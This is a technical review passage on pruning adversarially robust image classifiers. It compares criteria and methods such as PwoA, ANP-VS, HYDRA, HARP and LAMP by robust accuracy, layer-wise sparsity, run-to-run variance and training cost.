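The length of the teacher's training can also affect the student's robustness. In the distillation experiments of *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, the student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% when the teacher had trained for 20 epochs and 0% when it had trained for 200. The proposed explanation is robust overfitting in the teacher. PwoA may be less affected because its student starts from the teacher's weights, but a group that downloads a robust network usually can't choose how long it was trained.

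### Two phases on the HSIC plane

Jian and colleagues plot each network's path during pruning on the "HSIC plane", whose axes are the last hidden layer's HSIC with the input and its HSIC with the label. At 4× pruning, PwoA ends with considerably lower HSIC with the input than pruning with the classification loss alone, which they interpret as a sign of greater robustness.

The path has two phases, which are clearest on MNIST. In the first, called "risky compression", the network's HSIC with the label rises, regardless of how its HSIC with the input changes. In the second, "robustness recovery", HSIC with the input falls while HSIC with the label stays high. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar sequence when training unpruned networks with HBaR, and linked it to earlier work on the information bottleneck, which describes a phase of fitting the labels followed by compression.

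In PwoA, the change of phase coincides with the start of fine-tuning, when the pull towards sparsity disappears, the mask becomes fixed and the learning rate changes. Any of these could redirect the path. The plot also leaves out a network pruned with distillation alone. Since distillation accounts for nearly all of the robustness in the ablation, it could have lowered the HSIC with the input, rather than the penalty. On unpruned networks, lower HSIC with the input didn't reliably accompany greater robustness, so the plot is weak evidence that the penalty works as intended.

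### One run per result

Jian and colleagues ran each experiment once. They argue that repeating runs from different starting weights doesn't apply, because every run starts from the same pretrained network. The only randomness left on clean images is the order of the training images, and they consider 150 epochs enough to make the results statistically significant. But measuring how much the results vary with that order requires repeated runs, however long each run is.

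The lack of repeated runs matters little for distillation, which raises robust accuracy by 20 points or more, but it matters more for the HSIC penalty, which adds only about one point. Wang and colleagues ran their HBaR experiments five times and found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 points. If PwoA varies as little, most of its HSIC gains are too large to be noise. The penalty also helped in all nine comparisons, which would happen about once in 500 tries if each comparison were equally likely to go either way.

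However, the comparisons may favour the penalty. Jian and colleagues searched over the loss weights and reported the best result for each combination. Distillation with the penalty has three weights to tune and distillation alone has one, so the search had more chances to find a good result with the penalty. They also select the model by balancing its clean and adversarial performance, so although the method prunes without adversarial examples, choosing its settings apparently requires them.

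## How much the choice of criterion matters after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts every surviving weight, so it can repair some of the damage from pruning the wrong weights. If it repaired all the damage, a criterion based on perturbation sensitivity would be no better than random pruning. In published comparisons, the choice of criterion changes robust accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a point to about ten points. Much of that range comes from differences in how robust the networks were and how much the method removed from each layer.

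### Five criteria with the same fine-tuning

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, removed whole channels from ordinary image networks according to five criteria, then fine-tuned the results in the same way:

- Random removal ignores the weights altogether.
- Magnitude adds up the squares of a channel's weights.
- Taylor multiplies each weight by its loss gradient and adds up the absolute values. Filter Robustness Estimation uses the same products, but with the adversarial loss.
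- Hessian uses second derivatives of the loss.
- LAMP, short for layer-adaptive magnitude pruning, judges a weight's size relative to the other weights in its layer.

All five criteria gave similar final clean and robust accuracy on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileViT-xs (a small network that mixes convolutions with a transformer). Accuracy held up until pruning had removed 60–70% of the channels, then fell for every criterion. The table compares the magnitude and Taylor criteria on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, after pruning removed about two thirds to three quarters of each network's arithmetic operations. The last two columns add adversarial fine-tuning and a rule that prunes sensitive layers less.

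| Network | Magnitude | Taylor | Magnitude, full method | Taylor, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.37 | 8.06 | 19.38 | 18.61 |
| MobileViT-xs | 16.75 | 15.02 | 24.84 | 25.44 |
| VGG-16 | 9.89 | 9.61 | 19.43 | 20.71 |

The two criteria differ by at most 1.73 points, and neither is consistently better. The full method, by contrast, adds 8 to 11 points to either one.

After pruning removed three quarters of the arithmetic from a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy under PGD was slightly lower with random removal (10.84%) than with magnitude pruning (13.30%). The magnitude-pruned network scored 3.73 points lower when the learning rate followed a cosine curve instead of dropping in steps, a larger difference than the 2.46 points between the two criteria. Bai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters more than the choice of criterion.

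### Module Robustness Sensitivity

Their own method leaves the criterion alone and changes how much each layer loses. It measures how much the loss on adversarial examples rises when someone alters one layer's weights in the most harmful way. For layer $l$ with weights $W_l$,

$$\text{MRS}(l) = L_{\text{adv}}(W_l^{\text{pert}}) - L_{\text{adv}}(W_l), \qquad \|W_l^{\text{pert}} - W_l\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\|W_l\|_2 .$$

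To find $W_l^{\text{pert}}$, the procedure freezes the other layers and changes $W_l$ to increase the adversarial loss, pulling it back whenever the change exceeds the limit. Components that are "sensitive" in this sense should be kept. Because the limit is proportional to the layer's own weights, multiplying a layer by ten and dividing the next by ten should leave the score unchanged but change the vulnerability of a feature.

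The scores then set the pruning ratios. The formula in the main text weights each layer by the inverse of its score, makes the weights sum to one, and multiplies them by the overall ratio. That can't reach the target. With ten equally sensitive layers and an overall ratio of 50%, each layer would lose only 5%. The algorithm in the appendix avoids the problem:

$$p_l = r - \Delta_l\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}), \qquad \Delta_l = \frac{\text{MRS}(l) - \mu}{\max_j |\text{MRS}(j) - \mu|},$$

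where $r$ is the overall ratio, $\mu$ the mean score, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ the limits for any one layer. It clips each ratio to those limits and rescales them all so that their mean equals $r$.

Suppose three layers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the overall pruning ratio is 50%, and each layer's ratio is limited to between 20% and 80%. The mean score is 0.3, so the values of $\Delta_l$ are −0.67, −0.33 and 1. The formula gives ratios of 90%, 70% and −10%, clipping changes these to 80%, 70% and 20%, and rescaling gives 71%, 62% and 18%. Within each layer, the magnitude or Taylor criterion still determines which channels are pruned.

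In a ResNet-18, the deeper layers generally scored highest on all three datasets tested. Lee and colleagues instead found that the highest scores from Masking Adversarial Damage cluster in the first layers. Both scores measure how strongly the adversarial loss depends on the weights, but they lead to different conclusions about which layers need protection.

The gain from the layer ratios alone is uncertain. Compared with magnitude pruning followed by the same kind of adversarial fine-tuning, they raise accuracy under PGD by 0.57 and 1.04 points on VGG-16 and by 1.89 points on a heavily pruned ResNet-18. The gain on a lightly pruned ResNet-18 is 10.28 points, but the baseline's 10.78% matches, to two decimals, the figures for two networks without any adversarial fine-tuning, so it may be a copying error. The gains for MobileViT-xs on CIFAR-10 are 3.9 to 5.4 points, but those networks also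 kept 3 to 4 percentage points more of their arithmetic operations than the baselines did.

### Networks with little robustness to lose

The finding that the choice of criterion hardly matters comes from networks that were never very robust. They started from ordinary training, and only a fifth of the data in the adversarial version of fine-tuning was adversarial. Those examples came from a single-step FGSM attack with a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the bound used for testing. The best networks in the table above reach about 25% accuracy under PGD-20, little more than half of what Mądry and colleagues reached without pruning.

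Several figures suggest that fine-tuning taught the networks to resist single-step attacks and little else. The ResNet-50 pruned with Taylor scores 72.21% under FGSM and 18.61% under PGD-20. When the training images for a ResNet-56 were all adversarial, as in standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell to 23.00% while accuracy under PGD was 46.49%. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The PGD attack was probably also too weak, since it left an undefended ResNet-50 with 10.09% accuracy.

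Such networks have little robustness for a criterion to protect. None of the five criteria measures feature vulnerability either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a vulnerability-based criterion would do better. A later version of the paper, retitled *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, fine-tunes with TRADES on ten-step PGD examples and adds AutoAttack to the evaluation, but its comparison of all five criteria still uses only PGD and FGSM.

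The choice of criterion still affects the result when a robust network is fine-tuned with full adversarial training. Lee and colleagues used their saliency score to remove 90% of the individual weights in a VGG-16, and after adversarial fine-tuning the network was still 5.4 points ahead of a randomly pruned one. Bai and colleagues removed channels and stopped at a lower compression, and either difference could affect how much the criterion matters. Removing channels mostly sets the width of each layer, and fine-tuning can then restore the lost features in whichever channels remain.

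### Ten methods under AutoAttack

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues avoids the weak attack. Of the 26 methods in their survey, 13 end by removing the smallest weights. Seven do so directly, four (including PwoA) after solving a constrained training problem, and two after applying a penalty that shrinks the weights. Another 11 rank weights or filters by an importance score. The survey includes neither ANP-VS nor the vulnerability filter pruning method DD-VFP.

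They had working code for 11 methods by their own count, and reported results for ten, including PwoA. They pruned a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at three sparsities each, and tested everything with AutoAttack at 8/255. An earlier paper from the group, *Samples on Thin Ice* (2023), re-evaluated only HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, and focused on how pruning moves the decision boundary.

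The table lists AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the methods most relevant here when they remove individual weights. Like HYDRA, HARP (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) learns an importance score for each weight, but it also tunes the share of weights removed from each layer. Piras and colleagues added the baselines in the last two rows.

| Method | Removes by | Share lost per layer | ResNet-18 dense | 90% | 99% | VGG-16 dense | 90% | 99% |
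|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | learned score | tuned | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.50 | 45.09 | 42.83 | 42.02 |
| Flying Bird | magnitude | tuned | – | 46.49 | 42.02 | – | 43.95 | 40.49 |
| HYDRA | learned score | equal | 46.92 | 43.34 | 38.80 | 42.78 | 43.81 | 35.56 |
| ADMM | magnitude | equal | 44.42 | 43.68 | 37.21 | 41.59 | 39.92 | 31.30 |
| Masking Adversarial Damage | saliency score | varies | 43.50 | 41.10 | 29.26 | 40.30 | 39.80 | 25.90 |
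| PwoA | magnitude | equal | 49.48 | 45.35 | 28.95 | 45.09 | 30.49 | 15.43 |
| Plain magnitude | magnitude | equal | – | 39.69 | 30.04 | – | 35.54 | 27.52 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | magnitude | varies | – | 42.19 | 36.98 | – | 40.12 | 33.07 |

HARP and Flying Bird are the only methods of the ten that stay above 40% at 99% sparsity. HARP learns its scores from the adversarial loss and Flying Bird removes the smallest weights, so a shared criterion can't explain their results. Piras and colleagues think the advantage comes from choosing a good sparsity for each layer.

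PwoA differs from ADMM mainly in that it trains on clean images instead of adversarial examples. On the ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, PwoA is 8.26 points behind ADMM, although it started from a dense network that was 5.06 points more robust. At 90% sparsity, PwoA is 1.67 points ahead. Both use the same criterion, so the training objective makes a large difference once few weights remain.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. The dense ResNet-18s range from 43.50% to 49.48%, about as wide a spread as that of the pruned networks in the table at 90%. HARP ranks above ADMM there, even though HARP loses 4.08 points from its dense network and ADMM loses only 0.74. Piras and colleagues also missed the published CIFAR-10 results for Masking Adversarial Damage by about 5 points, so HYDRA's lead over it in all six CIFAR-10 settings may be weak evidence about the score itself.

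Run-to-run variation also looks large. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 from Flying Bird scores 39.81% at 90% sparsity and 47.43% at 95%, and halving the remaining weights is unlikely to have caused that 7.6-point gain.

Filter removal is closer to what ANP-VS does, and TwinRep was the best of the four re-tested methods at it in all six CIFAR-10 settings. TwinRep writes each weight as the product of two learned numbers during adversarial training, which tends to shrink the weights, and then prunes by magnitude. On VGG-16 with 75% of the network removed, it reached 42.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 39.14% for HARP and 37.74% for ADMM. A vulnerability-based method would have to beat TwinRep, which didn't exist in 2020.

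### Robustness at other perturbation sizes

AutoAttack tests one perturbation bound at a time. Piras and colleagues also ran HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. If the smallest perturbations for four images are 2, 6, 9 and 15 on the 0–255 scale, robust accuracy on those images is 75% at a bound of 5, 50% at 8 and 25% at 12. One run therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. HO-FMN first tunes its settings on 2,048 images per network.

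On CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust at small perturbations, Flying Bird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at larger ones. A ranking of criteria at 8/255 may therefore not hold at 4/255 or 16/255. This matters for methods such as ANP-VS, whose training and testing used a single perturbation bound on each dataset.

### How much each layer loses

LAMP makes it possible to separate the ranking of weights from the split between layers. It gives each weight $w_u$ the score

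$$\frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v:\,|w_v| \ge |w_u|} w_v^2},$$

where the sum runs over the weights in the same layer that are at least as large, and removes the lowest scores across the whole network. Suppose one layer has the weights 3 and 1, another has 0.3 and 0.1, and two of the four must go. Magnitude ranked across the network would delete the whole second layer and cut the network in two. Under LAMP, the smaller weight in each layer scores 0.1 and the larger scores 1, so each layer loses one weight.

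LAMP ranks the weights within a layer exactly as magnitude does, so it changes only how sparsity is split between layers. It takes almost no compute, and in the benchmark it added 2.4 to 6.9 points to plain magnitude pruning. At 99% sparsity on the ResNet-18, magnitude with LAMP beat five of the ten published methods, including PwoA.

HYDRA, which learns its scores but prunes the same fraction of every layer, beat magnitude pruning by 3.7 to 10.1 points. LAMP closed about half to four fifths of that gap without learned scores. Differences in starting networks or fine-tuning may also explain part of the gap, because HYDRA and magnitude pruning performed much more similarly when Lee and colleagues retrained both in the same set-up.

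In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the split between layers a better-matched test. They ran HARP and HYDRA with the same training loss (TRADES), number of epochs and attack settings. The results below show each method's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, before the improvement that their paper proposes.

| Sparsity | ResNet-18, HARP | ResNet-18, HYDRA | VGG-16, HARP | VGG-16, HYDRA |
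|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 | 47.55 | 45.20 | 44.63 |
| 90% | 49.47 | 46.76 | 45.53 | 43.07 |
| 95% | 48.29 | 42.95 | 44.74 | 40.75 |
| 99% | 42.24 | 36.10 | 41.38 | 33.24 |

HARP's lead grows from about one point at 80% sparsity to between six and eight at 99%. Both methods learn a score for each weight from the adversarial loss, so the most likely cause is how they divide the pruning between layers. ANP-VS also lets this division vary, because it masks each unit separately and sets no quota per layer. ADMM does set quotas, so part of ANP-VS's gain over it could come from the varying division rather than from perturbation sensitivity.

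Heavy pruning may also do damage that depends on the position of the removed weights. Feng and colleagues link the loss of robustness at high sparsity to the condition number, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. For a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), it is 3. Removing one of the 0.5s lowers it to 1.6, and removing one of the 1s raises it to 5.8. Magnitude pruning would remove a 0.5, which is the better choice here, but it does not guarantee the better choice in general. If conditioning matters as much as they argue, a criterion could help by protecting it, without measuring feature sensitivity.

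### Stabilising learned scores

*S2AP* addresses another weakness of learned scores. HYDRA and HARP keep the weights with the $k$ highest scores, so a tiny change in a score can swap one weight for another and make the loss jump. For example, if $k = 2$ and four weights have scores 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, raising the third score by 0.02 replaces the second weight with the third.

S2AP makes the scores settle where such swaps do little harm, by solving

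$$\min_s \max_z\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta \odot M(s+z, k)\big), \qquad \|z_l\| \le \gamma\,\|s_l\| \;\text{ for every layer } l,$$

where $M$ turns the scores $s$ into a mask and $z$ is a small change to the scores. On each batch, it takes one step to find a $z$ that raises the loss, computes the gradient for the scores at $s+z$, and applies the update to $s$. The limit $\gamma$ is between 0.001 and 0.0075, depending on the network and dataset. The gradient passes through the mask as if the mask's derivative were 1, since its true derivative is zero almost everywhere.

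The masks changed less during the search, and robust accuracy rose. With HARP on CIFAR-10, the gain under AutoAttack was 0.66 to 1.24 points across all eight combinations of network and sparsity. With HYDRA on ResNet-18, it was 0.51 to 1.26 points. S2AP also replaces ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with a version that perturbs the weights in the same way, so the gain does not come from the mask alone. Piras, Zhao and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ by the highest robust accuracy, a tuning step that the original methods lack.

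S2AP measures how sensitive the loss is to the pruning scores, not how features respond to altered images. Its results still give a sense of how much a better mask search can add once sparsity is well divided among layers. Its gain of one point is about what the HSIC penalty added to distillation in PwoA, and less than the suppression loss added to a dense network in ANP-VS.

### A decisive comparison

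A test of whether perturbation sensitivity is a better pruning criterion than magnitude would start every run from the same adversarially trained network and keep the number of units removed from each layer the same across runs. The runs would differ only in how units are chosen within a layer: at random, by magnitude, by vulnerability, by estimated effect on the adversarial loss, or by the ANP-VS mask. Every run would then use the same adversarial fine-tuning and checkpoint rule, and the resulting networks would be evaluated with AutoAttack at 8/255 and a minimum-norm attack such as HO-FMN.

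ANP-VS sets its own layer widths through the sparsity prior, so the simplest way to compare criteria at equal widths is to run ANP-VS first and copy its widths to the others. If random units at those widths do as well after fine-tuning, the mask is useful as a search for layer widths, and which units it keeps doesn't matter. Repeating the experiment at widths from another method, such as HARP, would show whether any advantage depends on the widths. Fine-tuning every network for several durations would show how quickly results for the different criteria converge.

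The number of runs matters as much as the design of the experiment. In the *S2AP* experiments, the standard deviation of robust accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.88 points for HARP on CIFAR-10 and reached 1.41 for HYDRA on ResNet-18. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five runs per criterion make a one-point difference three times its standard error. With 1.4 points, this takes about 35 runs. At either noise level, the five-run averages in the ANP-VS paper could be used to detect a four-point gain, but not the 0.58-point gain from adding its suppression loss to a masked network.

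## What these methods save in training and at run time

A small robust network requires computation to adversarially train the dense network, to prune and fine-tune it, and to run the result. ANP-VS reduces the computation needed to run the finished network, and PwoA reduces the computation needed to prune it. Neither reduces the computation needed for adversarial training.

### Counting gradient passes

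An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute how the loss changes with each weight. Each PGD step also takes a forward and a backward pass, to find how the loss changes with each pixel. Ten-step PGD training therefore takes 11 forward-backward passes per batch, ten to build the adversarial images and one to update the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with a $K$-step attack takes roughly $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training. Ten steps is the typical default in research code, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

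Adversarial training usually slows training by less than the number of forward-backward passes would suggest. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes with clean images and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with 8 times as many passes. For a ResNet-50 with 20-step PGD, *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 123.85 seconds per epoch against 19.25 for ordinary training, which is 6.4 times as long, compared with 21 times as many passes. Part of the difference may come from work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that ten-step training took 5.3 times as long as a single-step method, close to the expected ratio of 11 to 2.

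### What ANP-VS saves

ANP-VS learns its mask on adversarial examples, so it runs the attack on every batch. Its loss for the weights also uses the clean images, for a total of about 12 forward-backward passes per batch on the CIFAR datasets. Madaan and colleagues say that ANP-VS adds almost no computation to adversarial training, which seems fair, but this also means that training gets no faster. ANP-VS starts from a network trained in the standard way, so it doesn't require training a dense robust network first.

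The savings come at run time. The table gives the remaining memory, then the factor by which the number of operations falls. The middle column shows the version of ANP-VS based on the information bottleneck.

| Dataset and network | ANP-VS | Information bottleneck version | Bayesian pruning, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 6.81% / 10.57× | 4.87% / 10.06× | 4.14% / 9.68× |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 12.27% / 2.41× | 12.09% / 2.43× | 12.41% / 2.34× |
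| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 16.74% / 2.02× | 16.46% / 2.06× | 18.59% / 1.95× |

Ordinary Bayesian pruning saves nearly as much as ANP-VS, so the savings come mostly from the sparsity prior, not the adversarial part of the method. The information bottleneck version is about as small as ANP-VS but 0.8 to 2.8 points less robust under PGD.

Madaan and colleagues report a memory figure of 12.27%, which they define as the space needed for feature maps relative to the original network. It is more likely the share of weights that remain, because their definition doesn't fit their other numbers. A standard VGG-16 for CIFAR images stores 276,480 feature values per image and performs about 313 million multiplications in its convolutions. Keeping 12.27% of the values would leave about 33,900, and the reported 2.41-fold saving in operations leaves 130 million multiplications. With 3×3 filters, each value takes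 nine multiplications per incoming channel, so the remaining values would need an average of 426 incoming channels each. But removing 76.5% of the units leaves only about 1,000 filters across 13 layers, or 76 per layer. If 12.27% is the share of weights, that would also explain the modest saving in operations, because the last six convolutional layers hold 88% of the weights but do only 39% of the multiplications.

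ANP-VS removes whole units, so ordinary hardware can use the savings, though these are operation counts, not measured times. In the same comparison, the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues sets 75% of weights to zero on CIFAR-10 but reduces neither memory (100%) nor operations (1.00×), because it removes individual weights.

### Training time for PwoA, HYDRA and AdvPrune

PwoA prunes a published robust network by training the pruned version to match the original's outputs on clean images, so it can skip generating adversarial examples. Jian and colleagues claim that HYDRA and AdvPrune (their name for the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues) need 4 to 7 times as much training time as PwoA to reach the same robustness.

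To measure this, they varied the mix ratio, the share of clean training images replaced with PGD-10 examples. They pruned each network at a rate of 4×, timed every run on one Tesla V100 GPU, and plotted accuracy under AutoAttack against training time. The claim compares PwoA's training time at a mix ratio of zero with the time each competitor needed to reach the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, neither competitor reached that accuracy at any mix ratio. On one of the CIFAR-10 WideResNets, PwoA no longer beat both competitors once all the training images were adversarial.

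The table shows WideResNet-34-10s that LBGAT had made robust. Each cell gives training time in hours, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset, pruning rate, mix ratio | AdvPrune | HYDRA | PwoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 4×, 0% | 2.62 / 0.00 | 5.70 / 0.00 | 9.33 / 26.44 |
| CIFAR-100, 4×, 20% | 12.14 / 14.95 | 18.69 / 22.81 | 17.03 / 27.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 16×, 20% | 12.08 / 8.40 | 18.77 / 21.95 | 17.09 / 25.28 |
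| CIFAR-10, 4×, 20% | 12.01 / 43.31 | 18.77 / 48.09 | 17.06 / 51.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 8×, 20% | 12.44 / 43.20 | 18.89 / 48.09 | 17.13 / 50.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 16×, 20% | 12.38 / 42.61 | 18.91 / 47.74 | 17.11 / 48.44 |

On clean images, PwoA is the slowest of the three methods to train, but the other two lose all their robustness. PwoA and AdvPrune both run for 150 epochs, so PwoA takes about 3.6 times as long per epoch as AdvPrune. The teacher adds only a forward pass to each batch and the HSIC tables are small, so most of the extra time is unexplained.

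At a mix ratio of 20%, PwoA is the most robust method in every row. It takes about 1.7 hours less than HYDRA and about five hours more than AdvPrune. AdvPrune is 5.8 to 7.8 points less robust than PwoA on CIFAR-10, and the gap is larger on CIFAR-100.

### How far the speed-up holds

The 4-to-7-times figure applies only to light pruning. On CIFAR-10 at a 16× pruning rate, PwoA reaches 43.33% accuracy on clean images. Jian and colleagues don't list the time for that run, but the same architecture took 9.18 hours on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images. HYDRA with 20% adversarial examples reaches 47.74% in 18.91 hours, more than four points higher in about twice the time. At 8×, HYDRA leads by two points, again in about twice the time. PwoA is therefore at most about twice as fast as HYDRA at these rates. If PwoA also uses 20% adversarial examples, it is more accurate than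 HYDRA but only about 10% faster.

Even at a 4× pruning rate, HYDRA comes within one percentage point of PwoA's accuracy on clean images (48.09% against 49.03%) in about twice the time. Much of PwoA's claimed speed-up at that rate comes from counting the extra time HYDRA needs to match PwoA's accuracy.

The set-up also puts HYDRA at a disadvantage. Jian and colleagues ran it with the TRADES loss, and they acknowledge that HYDRA does well on networks trained with TRADES but worse on those trained with LBGAT. They ran both competitors with the settings recommended in the original code, but they searched for PwoA's loss weights. The reported hours cover a single run and exclude that search.

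Jian and colleagues also compared PwoA with APD, a 2021 method that distils from a non-robust teacher on adversarial examples. Both pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 4×. PwoA reached 49.61% accuracy under PGD-10 in 1.88 hours, while APD reached 45.61% in an estimated 2.46 hours. The APD accuracy comes from its original paper, and Jian and colleagues estimated its time by running distillation alone on adversarial examples. PwoA saves only about a quarter of the time because it trains for 150 epochs and APD for 60.

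### Costs that the comparison leaves out

PwoA's hours don't include the time taken to train the robust network it starts from. HYDRA and AdvPrune start from the same network, so this doesn't favour PwoA over them, but the relative saving is smaller for anyone who has to train that network first.

AdvPrune's clean-image run took about 63 seconds per epoch on the WideResNet. Scaling that time by the number of passes gives a rough estimate of 19 hours for 100 epochs of ten-step PGD training, twice PwoA's pruning time. Adding 19 hours to each method reduces PwoA's saving from 4–7 times to 2–3 times. A group that prunes one network to several sizes could divide the 19 hours among the pruned versions. The comparison with APD changes more, because APD's teacher needs no adversarial training.

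The other omission is the computing resources needed to run the network. PwoA removes individual weights, which makes the file smaller on any machine. With 32-bit weights and one bit per position to record which weights survive, 4× pruning cuts storage to about 28% of the original and 16× pruning to about 9%. But the network runs faster only with hardware or software that skips the zeros, such as a suitably programmed chip.

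### Cheaper adversarial training

PwoA is worth using because adversarial examples take a lot of computation to generate, but they now take less than they used to, and the main ideas for reducing that computation are older than PwoA. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues trains on each batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. On the WideResNet, it took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training, and had 46.82% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.84% for seven-step PGD training.

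Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained with FGSM, a single-step attack, started from a random point. One epoch then takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. With other standard accelerations, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. However, single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD, a failure called "catastrophic overfitting". When Wong and colleagues started from the unaltered image, or doubled the step size to 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.00% while clean accuracy stayed above 85%.

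Later methods are more stable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) re-implemented more than twenty low-compute training methods with the same architecture, schedule and data, and tested them with AutoAttack. LIET, a single-step method from 2025, keeps label information out of part of training. The PGD networks here use weight averaging, meaning they are evaluated with a running average of their weights.

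| Dataset | LIET, AutoAttack | LIET, seconds | PGD training, AutoAttack | PGD training, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64 | 2,344 | 26.90 | 7,015 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88 | 11,463 | 19.77 | 28,573 |

LIET takes 33% to 40% of the time and is at most half a point less robust. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so an independent test would be useful, but their code is public. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues is also fast but does worse. It averaged 43.09% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, so some runs may still overfit catastrophically.

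Attacking fewer images also saves training time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that attacking a selected 20% of the images cut training on CIFAR-100 from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes, with higher robust accuracy than attacking all of them. The method resembles the 20% mix ratio of Jian and colleagues but adds a rule for choosing the images. The rule might also help HYDRA and AdvPrune at a low mix ratio.

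These results weaken the case for avoiding adversarial examples during pruning. PwoA took 1.88 hours to prune a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while LIET trained a dense, robust ResNet-18 from scratch in 43 minutes. The GPUs may differ, and the LIET network still needs pruning. But the number of passes suggests that AdvPrune would take about twice as long with single-step adversarial examples as with clean images. On the WideResNet, that would be 5.2 hours, compared with 9.33 hours for PwoA.

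It's unclear how much robustness would survive. Pan and Yao tested only dense networks. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned pruned networks partly on weak single-step examples, and those networks resisted little beyond single-step attacks. A stable method such as LIET, used at the full bound, might do much better.
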